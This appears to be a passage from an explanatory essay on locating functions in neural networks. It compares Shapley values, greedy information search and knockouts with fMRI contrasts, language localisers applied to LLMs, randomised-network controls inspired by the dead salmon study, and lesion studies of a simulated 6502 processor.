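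Measuring the interaction between two nodes distinguishes redundancy from encryption, which Shapley values alone don't do. The interaction is the average contribution of one node when the other is present minus its average contribution when the other is absent. It is −1 bit for two copies and +1 bit for the encrypted pair. (Interaction information has the opposite signs.) In the worms, ASE and ASH had a negative interaction for three of the four attractants, so each contributed less when the other was intact.

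Kaufman and colleagues keep the individual weights c_R and drop the small ones. They applied this to five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light, and every combination that remained included the gene RAD18. RAD18 is therefore indispensable to the other genes' contributions, which can't be seen from a list of five Shapley values. With 20 nodes there are over a million weights, so the result is only readable if nearly all of them are close to zero.

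Another objection is that a random order typically tests a node when half of the others are already missing, and a network that damaged may behave in ways that reveal little about how it normally runs. Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are removed. A filter therefore gets credit only from orders in which it is among the first tenth to be removed, so its value mainly describes a nearly intact network. That seems reasonable, but the result then depends heavily on how the experimenter replaces missing activations, because a less disruptive replacement would keep the network working after more removals. Li and Janson's optimised constants would be worth trying as replacements.

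Scoring nodes by the information in their recorded activations avoids the problem, since nothing is switched off. But an idle copy of a node gets as much credit as the original. If data are scarce, nodes also get credit for information they don't have, because plug-in estimates for the larger sets are too high.

### Choosing between them

A greedy search on unconditional information is better for finding a small set of nodes from which one can read the label, because it accounts for what the other nodes in the set already hold. Shapley values are better for comparing how much individual nodes contribute, for example when measuring smearing, because running totals depend on the removal order. SHAP is the right choice for questions about a single image. These methods show whether the output depends on a node only if the score comes from ablation or, for SHAP, is computed under the independence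 assumption.

Both the greedy order and the Shapley values are easy to calculate for a layer of 20 nodes, and the nodes on which they disagree are worth examining. A node may have a substantial Shapley value even though removing it in a greedy search on unconditional information lost nothing. If the remaining nodes still held everything the full layer holds, the node's information was redundant. If an earlier removal had already destroyed that information, the node may instead have held part of an encrypted message whose other part was gone.

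## Comparing the method with functional localisation in fMRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the best-known way to locate a function in a living brain. It measures the firing of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, and within a few seconds the blood vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the tissue needs. The scanner can detect this change because oxygen alters the magnetic properties of blood. Every second or two, it records one value for each voxel, a cube of tissue two or three millimetres wide that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

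### A contrast and a test for each voxel

The whole brain is always active, so researchers compare two conditions that differ mainly in the function of interest. To find language areas, they have people in the scanner read sentences for some of the time and lists of made-up words for the rest. Both conditions involve looking at letters, so a stronger response to the sentences probably has to do with language. In simplified form, the researchers calculate for each voxel

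t = (m₁ − m₂)/s,

where m₁ and m₂ are the average signals in the two conditions and s is the standard error of their difference. A large t is unlikely if the voxel responds equally to both.

With 50,000 voxels, though, some will reach a large t by chance. A threshold of p < 0.001 would give about 50 false positives even if there were no real difference between the two conditions in any voxel. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests, so keeping the risk of any false positive at 5% requires p < 0.000001 for each voxel. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. Researchers can also accept only clusters of neighbouring voxels that are larger than chance would usually produce.

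The exact position of a language area varies from person to person. Many researchers therefore run a short contrast, called a functional localiser, in each participant, then use separate experiments to study the voxels it identifies.

A contrast tests voxels one at a time, so it shares the main weakness of ranking nodes by their individual information. In the pair with a key and an encrypted bit, each node is on half the time whatever the label, so t is zero for both. A contrast would also miss a voxel that recorded the sum of the two nodes. The sum completely determines the label, because it is 0 or 2 when the label is 0 and always 1 when the label is 1, but its average is 1 in both cases.

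### Decoding from groups of voxels

Multivoxel pattern analysis looks at several voxels together. Researchers train a classifier on the voxel patterns from some scans and test whether it can identify the condition in the others. This can work even if no single voxel passes the t-test, because many small differences add up. The classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum for the information in the pattern. With two equally likely conditions, a true accuracy of 80% means the voxels hold at least 0.28 bits about the condition. However, the classifiers are often linear, and a linear classifier can't decode an XOR.

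A searchlight repeats this analysis for each voxel in the brain, decoding the condition from the voxels in a small sphere around it and assigning the accuracy to the central voxel. A sphere with a radius of two voxels contains 33 voxels. A brain of 50,000 voxels therefore requires 50,000 analyses, although there are about 10^118 possible sets of 33 voxels. The method tests only the spheres, on the assumption that voxels holding related information are close together.

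A fully connected layer has no such neighbourhoods, so the greedy search follows the information losses instead.

Searchlight accuracy corresponds most closely to unconditional information, because it depends only on the information in the sphere's own voxels. Estimating relay information would also require the person's response and the state of the rest of the brain. A study with tens of thousands of voxels and perhaps a few hundred scans would have far too little data for this.

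### What carries over to networks

Hintze and Adami point out that fMRI detects both the activity of the neurons involved in a task and the clusters those neurons often form, so functional and physical modules coincide in the results. Neither property helps locate functions in an artificial network. A node takes the same number of multiplications whether or not the output depends on its result, so there is no equivalent of oxygen use, and a node's position in the layer has no meaning.

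Both points are correct, but they don't rule out using activity to locate functions. fMRI measures blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, whereas a network's activations can be read directly, so a contrast between two conditions is easy to calculate. A searchlight could also make sense in networks whose nodes have meaningful positions, such as those trained with a penalty on connections between distant nodes.

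Hintze and Adami hope that their method will eventually find relay neurons in brains too. They expect this to be hard, because it requires recording the state of every neuron. A brain also processes information continuously, so the recording would need separate time bins for input, relay and output. fMRI wouldn't be enough, since each voxel mixes the signals of many neurons.

Brain research and network analysis have similar limits on what each type of evidence can establish:

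| In the brain | In a network | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI contrast | Comparing each node's activations in two conditions | Whether a place responds differently |
| Pattern analysis | Unconditional information of a set | Whether one can read the condition there |
| Lesion | Knockout | Whether behaviour depends on it |

Relay information takes the output into account, unlike the first two methods in the table, but it still needs support from experiments that disable part of the system, as fMRI does.

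For language, some of that support comes from people with brain damage. According to *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024), people with damage confined to the language areas have serious difficulty with language but can mostly still do arithmetic, reason, and understand what others are thinking. Such lesions are less precise than knockouts because a stroke doesn't follow the boundaries of a function and other brain regions may take over afterwards.

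### Using a language localiser on language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the brain localiser to language models almost unchanged. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every layer's output activations for the last token. They then ran a t-test for each node and selected the nodes with the highest positive t-values. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 output activations each, which makes 131,072 nodes, and the top 1% is 1,310 nodes.

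They ablated the top 0.125% to 1% of the nodes in ten models and tested the models on three sets of language tasks. They also ablated equally many nodes chosen at random from the rest, three times per model. Ablating the top 0.125% reduced performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random nodes. In LLaMA-3-8B, 0.125% would be only 163 nodes.

The damage was also obvious in the text the models produced. After the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues with the lazy dog. It still did so after losing 1% of its nodes at random, but after losing the top 1% it mostly repeated the word "fool".

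The selected nodes also responded to new material much as human language areas do. They responded most to normal sentences, and more to natural language than to equations or computer code. Randomly chosen nodes responded differently.

This is good evidence that the localiser finds nodes the models depend on, but not that it finds all of them or a minimal set. If a hundred nodes hold copies of the same information, they all get similar t values and the localiser may select them all, while it misses an encrypted pair.

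The test could miss other nodes if it ignores the sign of their activations. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), who followed the same procedure in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, describe it as comparing absolute values. A node at 0.9 for sentences and −0.9 for non-words would then have t = 0, although it distinguishes the two perfectly. The procedure also leaves out nodes that respond more to non-words, which may be just as informative.

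It is less clear whether the selected nodes serve only language. The paper says that a model without its language nodes can't understand any task that comes in words. But Martin Schrimpf, one of the paper's authors, suggests in a news article (Peterse, 2025) that such a model "could probably still work well on everything else", though he notes that they hadn't tested this. The paper's version seems more likely for a model whose only input is text. One could test this by giving the ablated models sums written entirely in symbols.

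### Narrower localisers for grammar

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the localiser to look for nodes that respond to particular grammatical phenomena. They had 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 phenomena, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect sentence. For each phenomenon in each of seven models, they selected the 1% of nodes that responded most strongly to the correct sentences compared with the incorrect ones.

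Their controls are worth copying. They ran the localiser separately on two halves of the sentences and found that 63% to 95% of the selected nodes were the same, depending on the phenomenon. When they used only correct sentences and randomly labelled half of them "incorrect", the overlap fell to about 1%, as expected from two random selections of 1% of the nodes. The localiser is therefore unlikely to be picking nodes with unusual activations regardless of grammar.

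For the ablation test, the experimenters selected nodes using one half of the sentences and measured accuracy on the other half. Zeroing the selected nodes reduced accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random nodes. Two models, Gemma (20.9 points) and Mistral (12.7), account for most of that reduction. The other five models lost 3.9 points on average, and one of them, DeepSeek, lost only 0.8. When the experimenters replaced activations with their means instead of zeros, ablating the selected nodes still reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones, so zeroing can't explain the whole difference.

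Ablating the selected nodes did not reduce accuracy significantly more for the phenomena with the most consistent nodes. A localiser can therefore select nearly the same nodes twice even when removing them has little effect on the model's accuracy.

The overlap between phenomena suggests that some nodes in these models specialise in particular kinds of grammar while others are shared across many phenomena. Sentences can require agreement between a subject and its verb, between a noun and its determiner ("this book", "these books"), or between a pronoun and the person it refers to. Nodes selected for one type of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for the other types, but by only 6% to 8% with those for other grammatical phenomena. No node in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, though one in Gemma was selected for 52.

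*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) also compares selected nodes with random ones, in Llama-3. Ablating the key nodes for verbs changed 46.3% of verb tags, while ablating random nodes changed 4.5%.

### Reasoning and theory of mind

The results are much weaker for functions other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted two other localisers. One, for demanding tasks, compares hard and easy arithmetic. The other, for theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe), compares ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Ablating the selected nodes had the expected effect in only three of ten models for demanding tasks and four of ten for theory of mind.

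*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It ablated the top 1% of nodes, the bottom 1% and random nodes, with 15 random selections per model.

Ablating the top nodes did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any benchmark. On one set of maths problems, ablating the bottom nodes did significantly more damage than ablating either the top nodes or random ones. Ablating the nodes selected for arithmetic harmed performance on theory-of-mind questions more than ablating the nodes selected for theory of mind did.

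Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied material, since their arithmetic consisted only of addition and subtraction. The small number of stories may be just as important. Selecting the top 1% of nodes always returns some, even if none of them responds differently to the two kinds of story, whereas an fMRI analysis with a corrected threshold can return no voxels. With ten stories of each kind, about 1% of nodes would reach a t value of roughly 2.5 by chance, so the selection could consist largely of noise.

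The harm from removing the bottom nodes is less surprising if the ranking runs from the highest t value to the lowest. Those nodes would then be the ones that respond most strongly in the opposite direction, and they could hold as much information about the difference as the top nodes.

These findings don't contradict the language results, which Jamaa and colleagues didn't retest and which came from a localiser with 24 times as many items as the theory-of-mind one. But they do mean that a localiser that works for language may not work for another function, so each localiser needs its own ablation test.

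### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose signal was significantly related to the task, but only because it did not correct for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that it is harder to get rid of there. Its version of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Probes, attribution methods and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

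In one experiment, researchers trained probes to predict from each layer of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive or negative. At every layer, the probes did much better than chance. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model was significantly better than these copies. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't have helped, because the probes really could detect the sentiment. The words themselves carry much of it, and random layers don't destroy it.

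To test a result, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1),

where k is the number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100.

Options include randomising all the weights, randomising a single block, shuffling the labels, rotating the activations at random, and using a copy of the network from partway through training. They test different things. Shuffling the labels tests whether there is any information about the label, while randomising all the weights tests whether that information came from training.

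The greedy search needs such controls because it produces a ranking for any network. Suppose it finds a pair of nodes with 0.4 bits of unconditional information about whether a picture is a 7. A random layer could also hold much of this information, because 7s already look different from other numerals in the pictures themselves. At 30 seconds per search, testing 100 random networks would take 50 minutes. If the final pairs in three of them held 0.4 bits or more, the p-value would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Relay information should be less affected when the whole layer is in the relay set, because an untrained network's output has little information about the label.

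Another control is to measure the information of the final set on new images. The search keeps the best-scoring set at each step, so it tends to favour sets that score too high by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a related error in neuroscience, where using the same data to select voxels and measure their effect produced correlations that were far too large. For MNIST, one could run the search on the training images and do the knockouts on the test images.

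Even with more data and better statistics, several explanations may fit equally well if two parts of a network can each produce the same behaviour alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, along with the uncertainty, rather than choosing one arbitrarily. For the greedy search, this means following each option when nodes tie for removal.

### Donkey Kong transistors

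Lesions can mislead as well. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Its design is fully known, so they could check whether the methods led to the right answers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

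They removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected one or two games. Some were necessary only for Donkey Kong, so one might conclude that they were Donkey Kong transistors.

This would be wrong, because the transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers. One game happens to need a particular circuit while starting up and the others don't, but a different game might need it too.

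Recordings were no more reliable. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the transistors that Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in setting it. When they averaged activity over small regions of the chip, roughly as fMRI does, the signals looked much like those from a brain and had rhythms that differed between regions. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.

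A hidden node in an MNIST network could be misleading in the same way. Suppose a node is necessary only for recognising 7s. It may respond to a long horizontal stroke at the top of the picture, which none of the other numerals usually has. Relay information and knockout would both identify it as a node for 7s, which would be correct for this task. But if letters were added to the task, the node might also be necessary for recognising T. It would then be better described as a stroke detector, and we could only find this out by testing the network on other inputs.

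Jonas and Kording suggest choosing tasks that isolate a single operation, for example by having the processor repeat the same calculation at every step. They also recommend testing methods on artificial systems that people already understand. The composite MNIST network is an easy test of this kind, and the n-Back Brains would be a harder one. Bohm and colleagues traced how these Brains encrypt and decrypt bits, so we could check whether a greedy search on the recordings finds the right nodes.
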